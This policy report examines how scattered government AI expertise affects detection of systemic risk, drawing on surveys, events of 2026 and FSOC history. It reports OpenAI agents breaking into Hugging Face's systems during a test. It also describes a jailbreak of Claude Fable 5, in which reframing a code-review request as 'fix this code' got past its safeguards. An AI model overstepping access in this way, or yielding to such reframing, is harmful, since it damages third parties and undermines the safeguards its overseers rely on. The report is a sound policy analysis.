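In the survey, authorities placed their own use of AI on a five-stage scale. Eight per cent made very limited use of it or none, 40 per cent were exploring it, 33 per cent were running pilots, 18 per cent were expanding its use and 2 per cent said it was transforming their organisation. A third of the authorities in rich countries had reached the last two stages, compared with a tenth of those in emerging and developing economies.

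Few authorities used AI to look for systemic risk. Of 107 authorities, four had fully introduced AI tools for monitoring it and 17 were developing or testing them. For surveillance across sectors and markets, two of 102 had fully introduced tools and 12 were developing or testing them. The most common use was detecting market misconduct, for which 31 per cent had introduced or were testing tools.

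The authorities' answers about obstacles are more informative about their expertise. Forty-eight per cent said a lack of training held back their own adoption of AI, 47 per cent named a lack of talent and 45 per cent inadequate technology. Seventy-nine per cent chose investment in tools, skills and test environments as a priority for overseeing AI in the industry, compared with 44 per cent of firms. Authorities would benefit from the money, so their stronger support is unsurprising, but their answers are consistent with the complaints about skills and pay from the United States and Britain.

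The survey also has very limited coverage of the United States, since only two of the 130 authorities operated in North America, while 35 operated in Europe. Three fifths were in emerging and developing economies. Participation was voluntary, and all the answers are the authorities' own assessments. Authorities interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, in which case the share of all authorities that collect data is below 24 per cent.

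### A more favourable survey

The Financial Stability Board had asked its members similar questions in early 2025, for its report that October. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority said they collected data on the use of AI, compared with a quarter in the later Cambridge survey.

The authorities probably did not stop collecting data between the two surveys. The Board's members come mostly from large economies and major financial centres, which tend to have better-funded supervisors. The Board also counted several kinds of data collection, including research with published figures and reports from other public bodies. An authority that uses job advertisements to estimate how many banks are hiring AI specialists might have said yes to the Board and no to Cambridge. It is therefore risky to apply the Cambridge figure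 to British or American supervisors in particular, or the Board's figure to the rest of the world.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have some of the best published data. They surveyed British financial firms in 2022 and 2024, and the Board's report sets out what changed:

- Outside suppliers provided 33 per cent of the firms' AI applications in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022.
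- The three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44 per cent of all those that firms named, up from 18 per cent.
- Firms considered only about 16 per cent of the applications from outside suppliers highly important to their business.

British regulators can therefore see dependence growing within finance, and they have some idea of how much of it matters. But their surveys were two years apart, and the share of the three largest model suppliers more than doubled in that time. Fewer than half of the authorities that responded to the Board collected data every year, and none did so more often. An official who wanted to know which banks relied on a failing model could be working from a list that is a year or two old.

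### Which risks are hardest to track?

Market correlations, in which AI leads many firms to buy or sell at the same time, are a risk in the Board's report that authorities find particularly difficult to track. Hardly any authority collects data on them. The main obstacle is working out what AI contributed. Two banks may sell the same bond because they use the same model or because they read the same news, and traders followed each other long before AI. The Board knows of no direct measure and suggests substitutes, such as how many firms use each popular model and how much freedom they give it to trade. It has found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets. The effect may be small, or it may be larger and have gone unnoticed because so few authorities are looking for it.

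One promising approach is to study what changes during outages. The Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Since an outage usually has nothing to do with the markets, a change in trading during one is more likely to come from the loss of the model. Researchers could use the same method outside finance. If hospitals took longer to discharge patients whenever a certain model was down, this would reveal a dependency that no hospital had reported. They would need hourly records from many hospitals, and someone would have to think of comparing those records with the outages.

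Authorities have made the most progress with dependence on outside suppliers, because they already had rules on how financial firms manage those suppliers. Even so, most only count AI applications and ask who developed each one. A few ask how important each application is, and they usually accept the firm's own judgement. The Board found little sign that any authority had examined in depth whether firms could switch suppliers. This is a serious omission, because a model that every bank uses is much less dangerous if all the banks can replace it within an hour.

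The long supply chain is part of the difficulty. A bank may buy a tool from a small software company, which uses an AI developer's model, which runs on another company's computers. The authorities generally survey the bank and not the AI companies, many of which are outside their legal reach. A bank can also download some published models without a contract, and it then has no supplier to put on the list.

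Other risks are hard to monitor for different reasons. Supervisors already inspect how individual banks manage their models, but they would have to combine findings from many inspections to see a sector-wide weakness. The Board could not suggest any specific indicator for misaligned AI systems, which behave in ways their developers or users did not intend.

Better surveys would help, but it is hard to get both a high response rate and detailed answers. One authority told the Board that it had achieved a very high response rate to a voluntary survey by keeping the questions simple. Such questions can establish who uses AI, but finding out whether a payment system would stop without it requires skilled staff to have long conversations with the people who run the system.

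Pooling what agencies know would solve only some of these problems. It could reveal a shared dependency, but it would not produce a measure of AI-driven correlations. Researchers have not yet developed a good one, so even a government with all its experts in a single agency would lack it.

### What British regulators lacked in 2022

*Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) reported on interviews with staff at large and small British regulators. It came out in July, four months before ChatGPT. The government's Office for AI commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

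The researchers wanted to develop a questionnaire that could track how ready every British regulator was for AI. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they found that there was no single list of British regulators, so they compiled their own. It ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses. They then tried out the questionnaire and held in-depth interviews at some of these bodies.

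Aitken and colleagues found gaps at three levels:

- **System.** Regulators did not coordinate enough with each other.
- **Organisation.** Individual regulators had trouble taking in new knowledge about AI, passing it on internally and putting it to use.
- **Participants.** Staff, including senior managers, needed more training.

The organisational gaps were the most prominent, according to Gilbert + Tobin, and the regulators attributed them largely to a lack of strong leadership. Pay and hiring, the usual explanations, may therefore be only part of the explanation. A regulator can recruit good data scientists and still be unable to judge an AI system if its managers do not know what to ask them.

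The regulators shared four main obstacles: limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination, weak management of change, and too little money. In the terms used here, the shortages of skills and money are mostly scarcity and the poor coordination is fragmentation, so regulators had both problems. They also lacked a common vocabulary, and one interviewee complained that people were talking about the same thing in different ways. Another complaint was that regulators too often treated each harm as a separate case and overlooked system-wide risks. Interviewees wanted someone to map where AI was in use, what risks it posed in each sector, and which of those risks no regulator covered.

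In the interviews, regulators assessed themselves, and nobody tested whether their staff could examine an AI system. The institute also had an interest in the result, because it proposed a shared hub at an independent centre of AI expertise, and it fits that description itself. But regulators of very different sizes described the same obstacles, so it is less likely that a few discontented interviewees shaped the findings.

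The research influenced the government's plans for regulators, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British project on technical standards for AI. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators build their expertise, but the Hub considered this too little for the whole system. If the 13 or more regulators with powers over AI shared it equally, each would get at most about £770,000. At the cost that IFP estimates for CAISI's technical staff, that would pay for roughly three people for one year.

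Later figures, such as Ofcom's count of its AI experts and the results of the two surveys of British financial firms, are more concrete but narrower in scope. None of this later work repeated the questions from 2022, so it cannot show whether the Farriers Registration Council, or any other small regulator, is better prepared now than it was then.

### The missing comparison

These studies document gaps in attention, data and skills. They do not show whether scattered expertise caused the gaps, or whether the gaps led a government to miss a systemic risk. Suppose that in two countries the bank supervisor and the health regulator each keep a list of AI suppliers. In one country the regulators compare lists every month, and in the other they have never met. Both countries would give the same answers about data collection, but only the first would be likely to notice that its banks and hospitals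 depend on the same model.

No study has compared governments that pool their expertise with governments that leave it fragmented and measured how well each detects systemic risk. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are few governments to compare, and those with a large central testing unit tend to have more experts in total. If Britain spotted a danger before a country with five specialists in five ministries, this could be because Britain's experts work together or because it has many more of them. Researchers also cannot count the risks that every government has missed until some of those risks cause harm.

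An exercise within one government would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could invent a fault in a widely used model and give each agency a few clues to it, much as Stasser and Titus did with their students. Some teams of officials would work in their own agencies and use the normal channels, while others with the same number of experts would work together from the start. The researchers could then record how many teams found the fault, how long they took and how often they reported a fault in a model that had none. A rougher test would be to record, after each real outage, how many hours a government needed to list the sectors that had lost a service.

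## What did the events of 2026 show about who knew what?

Several alarms over AI in 2026 can roughly substitute for the missing comparison, because in each one the US government had to work out quickly what an AI system could do. In most of them, someone in government already knew much of what was needed, but other officials made the decisions and sometimes kept the experts' findings secret. Much of the record comes from unnamed officials, some of whom were taking sides in the disputes they described.

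### Mythos and the first scramble

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, arguing that the model was too good at cyberattacks for general release. The NSA was one of them, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which summarises an Axios report based on two unnamed sources. Meanwhile, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

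The NSA used Mythos to search its own networks for weaknesses, according to Geo News' *Why is NSA using Anthropic's ‘Mythos’ despite Pentagon ban?* (2026). CISA, which helps power companies and hospitals defend themselves, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. This looks like fragmentation, unless the NSA was passing on what it learned.

Financial authorities also needed to understand Mythos, because banks run many old computer systems. The US Treasury has no testing unit like CAISI. On 17 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss how the government might use the model. Anthropic's account of its own model was no substitute for a test, and CAISI, which had a testing agreement with the company, was an obvious place for the Treasury to seek one. Axios reported that in Britain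 AISI had access to Mythos and the intelligence services used the model through AISI. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority could therefore ask a public body with first-hand knowledge of the model, although they had no legal right to AISI's results.

In the same month, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the post, according to Transformer. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic (the report appears in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CAISI's staff kept testing models throughout, but an acting director with another full-time job has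 less time to press their findings on the White House.

### The June order

The White House was ready to sign an order on frontier models in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but cancelled after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a new model before other partners received it. The final version allowed up to 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation.

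The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows:

| Body | Main tasks |
| --- | --- |
| NSA | Helps design secret tests of models' hacking abilities; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the scheme for early access; sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
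| CISA | Helps design the tests and the scheme; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Gives advice on the tests and the scheme |

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI belongs to NIST and was already testing unreleased models. The Journal's unnamed sources said some officials complained that the order had set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

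The clearinghouse could help with one kind of systemic risk, a flaw in software that banks, hospitals and power companies all use. If a model finds such a flaw, the agencies can check it and help get a patch to everyone. But the secret tests cover only hacking, so a model could pass all of them and still leave allergies out of patients' notes.

The three agencies designing the scheme also differed in staffing and expertise. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. The Brennan Center adds that the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead government-wide work on AI risks. That left the NSA as the strongest technical partner.

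### CAISI stops publishing its assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Journal attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said some officials saw the move as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that many agencies were contributing to a joint effort.

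The same sources said the White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A national-security memo from early June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out.

Some of CAISI's work still came out. In October, Scale AI published the chemistry test it had built with the centre, and CAISI and the NSA issued joint advice on AI incidents. But a month later the centre had still not resumed its research publications, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In August, members of Congress had begun asking why.

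The halt probably mattered most to agencies outside the security field. The NSA can get CAISI's findings through the TRAINS taskforce, but a state attorney general or a hospital inspector would have relied on the public reports.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

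The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the model refused when testers asked it to review code containing known flaws, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. After a few more steps, it wrote scripts to test the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, considered this ordinary defensive work. More than a hundred security experts and executives called for an end to the controls.

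An unnamed senior administration official gave a different account, telling Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes. Both accounts appear in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

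Anthropic then tested whether eight other models, including older ones of its own and two from OpenAI, could produce the report's one example of an actual exploit. All eight could, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat the test because several of the models were on general sale. The government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and may have had undisclosed reasons for it. On the public evidence, the workaround was too minor to justify withdrawing the models.

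Officials could have asked people who knew Fable well. The US government and AISI had both tested its safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and that Fall reportedly briefed officials, or was briefed himself, on what it could do. Yet CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions, including Cairncross, Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but no one from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

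Fragmentation explains little of this. CAISI, which did the testing, and the bureau that controls exports are both part of the Commerce Department and answered to the same secretary. The department had the expertise but gave it little weight when it acted.

How the dispute ended supports this reading. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The public could not check this because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. But Transformer attributes the reopening of access to pressure on the Commerce Department from Bessent and Wiles, not to CAISI's findings.

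The controls ended on 30 June. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports, citing unnamed sources, that officials had complained that Anthropic released Fable without waiting for the new clearinghouse. However, the order did not require the clearinghouse until 2 July or the testing scheme until 1 August, so the first dispute under the order began and ended before either was due.

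The dispute also affected the NSA. On 24 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency's staff could no longer use the model. Three weeks earlier, Trump had given the NSA's director the job of judging frontier models, and Mythos 5 was one of the most important.

OpenAI's next release went more smoothly but followed a similar pattern. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch. CAISI again played only a marginal role, according to Transformer.

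### AISI's part in testing the same models

AISI was the more visible tester of these models, since the developers' documents credit findings to it but none to CAISI. It also seems to have better connections within its government. Transformer notes that AISI contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their computers. But Britain did not have to decide whether to withdraw Fable, so nobody knows whether ministers would have listened to AISI if it had disagreed with them. As written, the American order covered all foreign nationals, including AISI's British testers, so Britain's main source of knowledge about Fable depended on a decision in Washington.

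### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Employees of the two companies were the first people in a position to understand what had happened. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August. CAISI kept a low profile as AI companies disclosed such incidents, according to the Associated Press.

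The main obstacle for government here was a lack of information. After a series of such failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports from companies were not enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more insight into how companies use AI internally. Better links between agencies would have helped little if none of them had the companies' records. Those links would have mattered later, when somebody had to decide which banks, hospitals or other agencies to warn.

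In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

### The NSA's growing role

The NSA was preparing for a larger role before the June order. In May, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, set up a task force to put commercial AI models on top-secret networks. A Cyber Command officer runs the task force, but most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI security centre, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three unnamed people.

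The administration reportedly completed its early-access scheme in early August but did not publish it. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. Kosiba did not name the companies in the talks, confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model, or say whether the scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

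The White House had meanwhile told developers that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Such models can already be missing from supervisors' lists of suppliers, so they may now go unchecked by both the scheme and the supervisors.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei names neither the models nor a source for this claim. If the claim is right, the United States has a body with both technical knowledge and real influence over releases, but outsiders cannot judge how well it uses either.

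VandeHei's main story concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, medical records and government messages private. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help break it. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei does not identify who supplied this account either.

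Parts of the story have since become public. In early December the NSA warned organisations to upgrade their encryption and published guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

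Almost every sector relies on encryption. The companies told agencies that understood the problem, and the NSA eventually warned everyone. VandeHei mentions no sector regulator among those who heard about it in the summer. An earlier warning would have given banks and hospitals more months to replace old systems, but it might also have shown hostile governments what to look for. The delay therefore seems to have been deliberate, unlike the accidental loss of information that fragmentation causes.

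### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the other members are:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
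- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The force reports to Trump and Wiles. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond. It will also review how organisations report hacks and other incidents involving AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That review could address the lack of information that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

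Its membership is broader than that of TRAINS in some ways and narrower in others. Ferguson represents a regulator with power over much of the economy, Clayton used to chair the SEC, and Kupor could help with hiring. But none of the four represents CAISI, CISA or the regulators of banks, medicines or energy. Clayton has an engineering degree, but all four made their careers mainly in law, business or investment, so they will need technical advice from others.

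CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could give the testers the influence they lacked in June, but it could also make it harder for them to report something the White House doesn't want to hear.

### The arguments for and against security-led testing

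The case for putting security agencies in charge is partly about skill. CAISI attacks models to find weaknesses, as the NSA can, but it is tiny and has no comparable body of codebreakers. VandeHei goes too far, though, in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the technical ability and staff to attack leading models and handle an encryption emergency. Security agencies can also test in secret. Attackers could use a public report on how to get round a model's safeguards as instructions, and companies may tell officials more if they trust them to keep it secret. Clayton has called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. After the encryption warnings, VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

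The critics object mainly to how little outsiders can check. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says an administration could in principle favour its friends. The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but wants published rules and a right to go to court.

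Some critics on the right agree that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had in practice created a system of advance approval. Lutnick's description supports this view. When the controls on Fable ended, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

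The two sides are partly arguing about different secrets. The government has good reason to hide a working method of attack, but that is not a reason to hide the rules for when a model can go on sale. It could publish those rules, and brief bank supervisors and hospital regulators on the results they need, without revealing how to carry out an attack.

### How much of this was fragmentation?

CISA's lack of access to Mythos in April fits the fragmentation argument best, and the export controls are a poor example of it. Moving more experts into CAISI would not have helped if officials still did not have to consult them. Requiring officials to get a written technical assessment before restricting a model might have done more, and it would have cost much less than a new agency.

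Officials restricted access to CAISI's reports, which had not been restricted before. Centralising control of testing therefore made the knowledge less widely available, even though the experts had not moved.

The public record probably understates fragmentation. Officials who lose an argument have a reason to call a reporter, so quarrels between Cairncross, Lutnick and Bessent reach the newspapers. But if a bank examiner and a hospital inspector each hold half the evidence and never speak, neither has anything to leak. The events of 2026 also mostly involved hacking by a few famous models that several agencies were already watching. They are weak evidence of what would happen if an ordinary model slowly began to make the same mistake in several sectors at once.

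## What happened when earlier threats fell between agencies?

Official inquiries can uncover what newspapers miss, because investigators can demand records from every agency and compare them. The United States held such inquiries after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after the financial crisis of 2008. In both cases, agencies had held different parts of the evidence, and Congress created new bodies to bring it together. Those bodies have now operated long enough for their work to be judged.

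### What US supervisors saw before 2008

The financial crisis grew out of a chain of transactions. Lenders made risky home loans and sold them to investment banks, which bundled them into securities and sold those to investors around the world. Many investors then bought credit default swaps, contracts that pay out, like insurance, if a security defaults or loses value. The insurance company AIG sold a large volume of these swaps, and no rule required it to set aside capital to cover the claims.

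Different supervisors watched different parts of the chain. At the end of 2005, five federal agencies shared oversight of about 8,800 banks and thrifts (savings banks specialising in home loans) and 8,700 credit unions, according to a Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The SEC oversaw the big investment banks. Swaps had almost no supervisor, because Congress had banned regulation of privately traded derivatives in 2000. State regulators supervised AIG's American insurance companies, while the federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the group as a whole. John Reich, who headed that office, later told investigators that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its swaps.

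The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in 2011 that officials thought risk had spread out when it had become concentrated. Banks believed they had sold their riskiest loans, and regulators saw banks making profits, but the losses ended up in a few very large institutions. When two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in June 2007, officials thought them "relatively unique", although many other funds faced the same risks. A month before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out who would lose money on Lehman's derivatives.

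Regulators lacked information, but the Commission wrote that they also had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, but it did not act in time despite warnings from many sources. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Office of Thrift Supervision identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the savings bank Washington Mutual and its subsidiary Long Beach between 2004 and 2008. Its examiners repeatedly reported the same weak lending standards. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

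Besides hiding risks, divided supervision made it easier not to act, because firms could avoid strict supervisors and weak supervisors could keep others away. Financial firms could choose their regulator, which the Commission described as a race to the weakest supervisor. Two federal agencies involved in disputes over jurisdiction stopped state regulators from reining in abusive lenders. The Senate investigators found that the Office of Thrift Supervision had kept the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insured Washington Mutual's deposits, from reviewing the bank's loan files.

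Only the six Democrats among the Commission's ten members endorsed its report (Insurance Journal, 2011). Three of the four dissenters objected that the majority had largely ignored the global nature of the crisis (RTTNews). Their objection matters here because Britain, which had a single regulator for banks, insurers and securities firms, still had to rescue several large banks. Fragmentation made American supervision worse, but a country could suffer a similar crisis without it.

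### The Oversight Council

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision but otherwise left the regulatory structure largely unchanged, according to *Financial Regulation* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The act brought the other regulators together in the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) rather than merging them.

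The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators and an independent insurance expert. Three state regulators and the heads of two Treasury offices attend without a vote. Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes the Council's powers and how often it has used them:

| Power | Effect | Use by late 2025 |
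| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations in the annual report | Not binding | Every year |
| Formal recommendation to a regulator | The regulator must follow it or explain in writing why not | Once, in 2012, on money market funds |
| Designating a financial company that is not a bank | The Federal Reserve supervises the company under stricter rules | Four companies, none since 2014; all had lost the status by 2018 |
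| Designating a payment or settlement system | The system must meet stricter standards for managing risk | Eight systems, all in 2012 |
| Advice on which agency is responsible for something | Not binding | Never |

The Council therefore relies mainly on its annual report. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) analysed 164 recommendations that the Council made on six kinds of risk in its reports for 2015 to 2022. In 55 per cent of them, the Council did not specify who should act, and it gave a date or timeline in only 7 per cent. Many were to "monitor", "assess" or "consider" a problem. The Council's staff replied that the agencies draft the recommendations together, so each knows which ones apply to it. But an outsider, such as a member of Congress, cannot easily tell which agency has failed to act on a recommendation.

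Rising interest rates were the Council's clearest test. They reduce the value of bonds that banks bought when rates were low. The Council warned about higher rates in its 2021 annual report, and its members and committees discussed them at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023. In its 2022 report, it asked supervisors to ensure that banks managed the risk soundly. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators took no public action until three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred in spring 2023. Supervisors often press banks in private, so they may have done more than the public could see. The agencies had shared what they knew and identified the right risk, but this did not prevent the failures.

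The Congressional Research Service gives two readings of the Council's first 15 years. In the more favorable one, the Council keeps regulators focused on financial stability at little cost and is ready to coordinate them in a crisis. The more critical reading is that it names so many threats that it prioritizes none, and that its need for consensus makes it slow. According to a law review article quoted by the Service, the Council's design makes it "a partisan player". For example, the Council set up two committees on climate change under one Treasury Secretary and disbanded them under another. In 2023, GAO told the Council to review its own effectiveness regularly, and as of March 2026 GAO still did not consider this done.

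### The Office of Financial Research

The same act created the Office of Financial Research to supply the Council with data and analysis. The office can require financial companies to provide data and can set standards for that data, but it cannot regulate the companies. Large banks fund the office through fees.

The Office of Financial Research had its greatest recent success in the market for repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities. Regulators could see about $7 trillion of these loans but had no data on those that two parties arranged directly between themselves. The office says its new data collection added more than $5 trillion, which means regulators had been missing about two fifths of the market they can now see. Agencies could not have closed this gap by sharing data, because none of them had the data on these loans.

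Congress created the office to help overcome fragmentation, but it was less successful at pooling analysts' work and became another separate group of experts. In 2016, GAO found that the office and the Federal Reserve had similar goals in monitoring systemic risk but did not work together in important ways, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2016).

The office has since lost about half its staff. It had 196 employees when President Trump's second term began in January 2025 and about 100 in March 2026, with a target of 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Current and former employees said the data team was down to a few people. The office's budget is due to fall from $101 million in 2025 to $62 million in 2027, though most of the final year's drop comes from the end of severance payments. The office has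 also closed a computing platform on which analysts from all the Council's agencies were meant to work together.

Republicans in Congress tried to defund the office in 2025, arguing that it duplicated other work. The Congressional Research Service partly agrees, because the Federal Reserve and academics publish similar research, but it notes that another agency would have to take over the new repo data. More than 50 former officials and academics called a large cut a mistake. The first Trump administration had already laid off 40 of the office's staff in 2018, according to Competition Policy International's *US*, and the Biden administration then rebuilt the office. A central pool of experts can therefore shrink and grow with each change of government, making it hard to keep people who remember the last crisis.

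### What the Council has done about AI

The Council first named AI as a risk in December 2023, when it warned of cyberattacks and faulty models (Insurance Journal, 2023). By December 2025, an AI working group was one of its four main areas of work, according to its minutes (FSOC, 2025). PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI* reports that the group was to identify valuable uses of AI for the agencies and encourage discussion with industry about responsible adoption.

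The Council has since paid at least as much attention to the benefits of AI as to its dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators in February 2026 that the Council should encourage companies to reduce a risk themselves before it recommended new regulation, according to IANS's *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system*. Between March and May, the Council and the Treasury held four meetings with banks, technology companies and regulators. Christina Skinner, who runs the Council's office, argued afterwards that outdated rules can discourage banks from innovating, which can threaten financial stability, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). She has a point about security, since a bank without AI tools may be worse at stopping attackers who have them. But a regulator that encourages every bank to adopt AI also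 needs to know whether they are all adopting the same model.

Some participants at the April meeting wanted groups from several sectors to share data on AI-related cyber risks, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). This sharing would extend beyond the Council's members, which include no regulator of hospitals, electricity or telecommunications.

In July the working group briefed the Council, which also discussed cybersecurity and AI's effects on jobs and capital markets (U.S. Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). The official summary of the September meeting mentions technological innovation but lists no separate item on AI (Newsroom America, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). Neither summary mentions a survey of which banks rely on which AI companies, though the members may have discussed one, since both meetings were closed to the public.

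The Council's strongest power, designating a company for supervision by the Federal Reserve, would be little use against a failing AI supplier. It applies only to companies that mainly do financial business, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic. The law lets the Council identify threats that arise outside finance, but the Council would then have to ask its members to act through the banks, or ask Congress for a new law. Congress has not acted on any of the Council's recommendations.

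### What the agencies knew before 11 September 2001

In its unanimous 2004 report, the bipartisan 9/11 Commission found similar failures among intelligence agencies. In January 2000, the CIA followed several suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Malaysia. It learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa, and by March it knew that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not have the two men put on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

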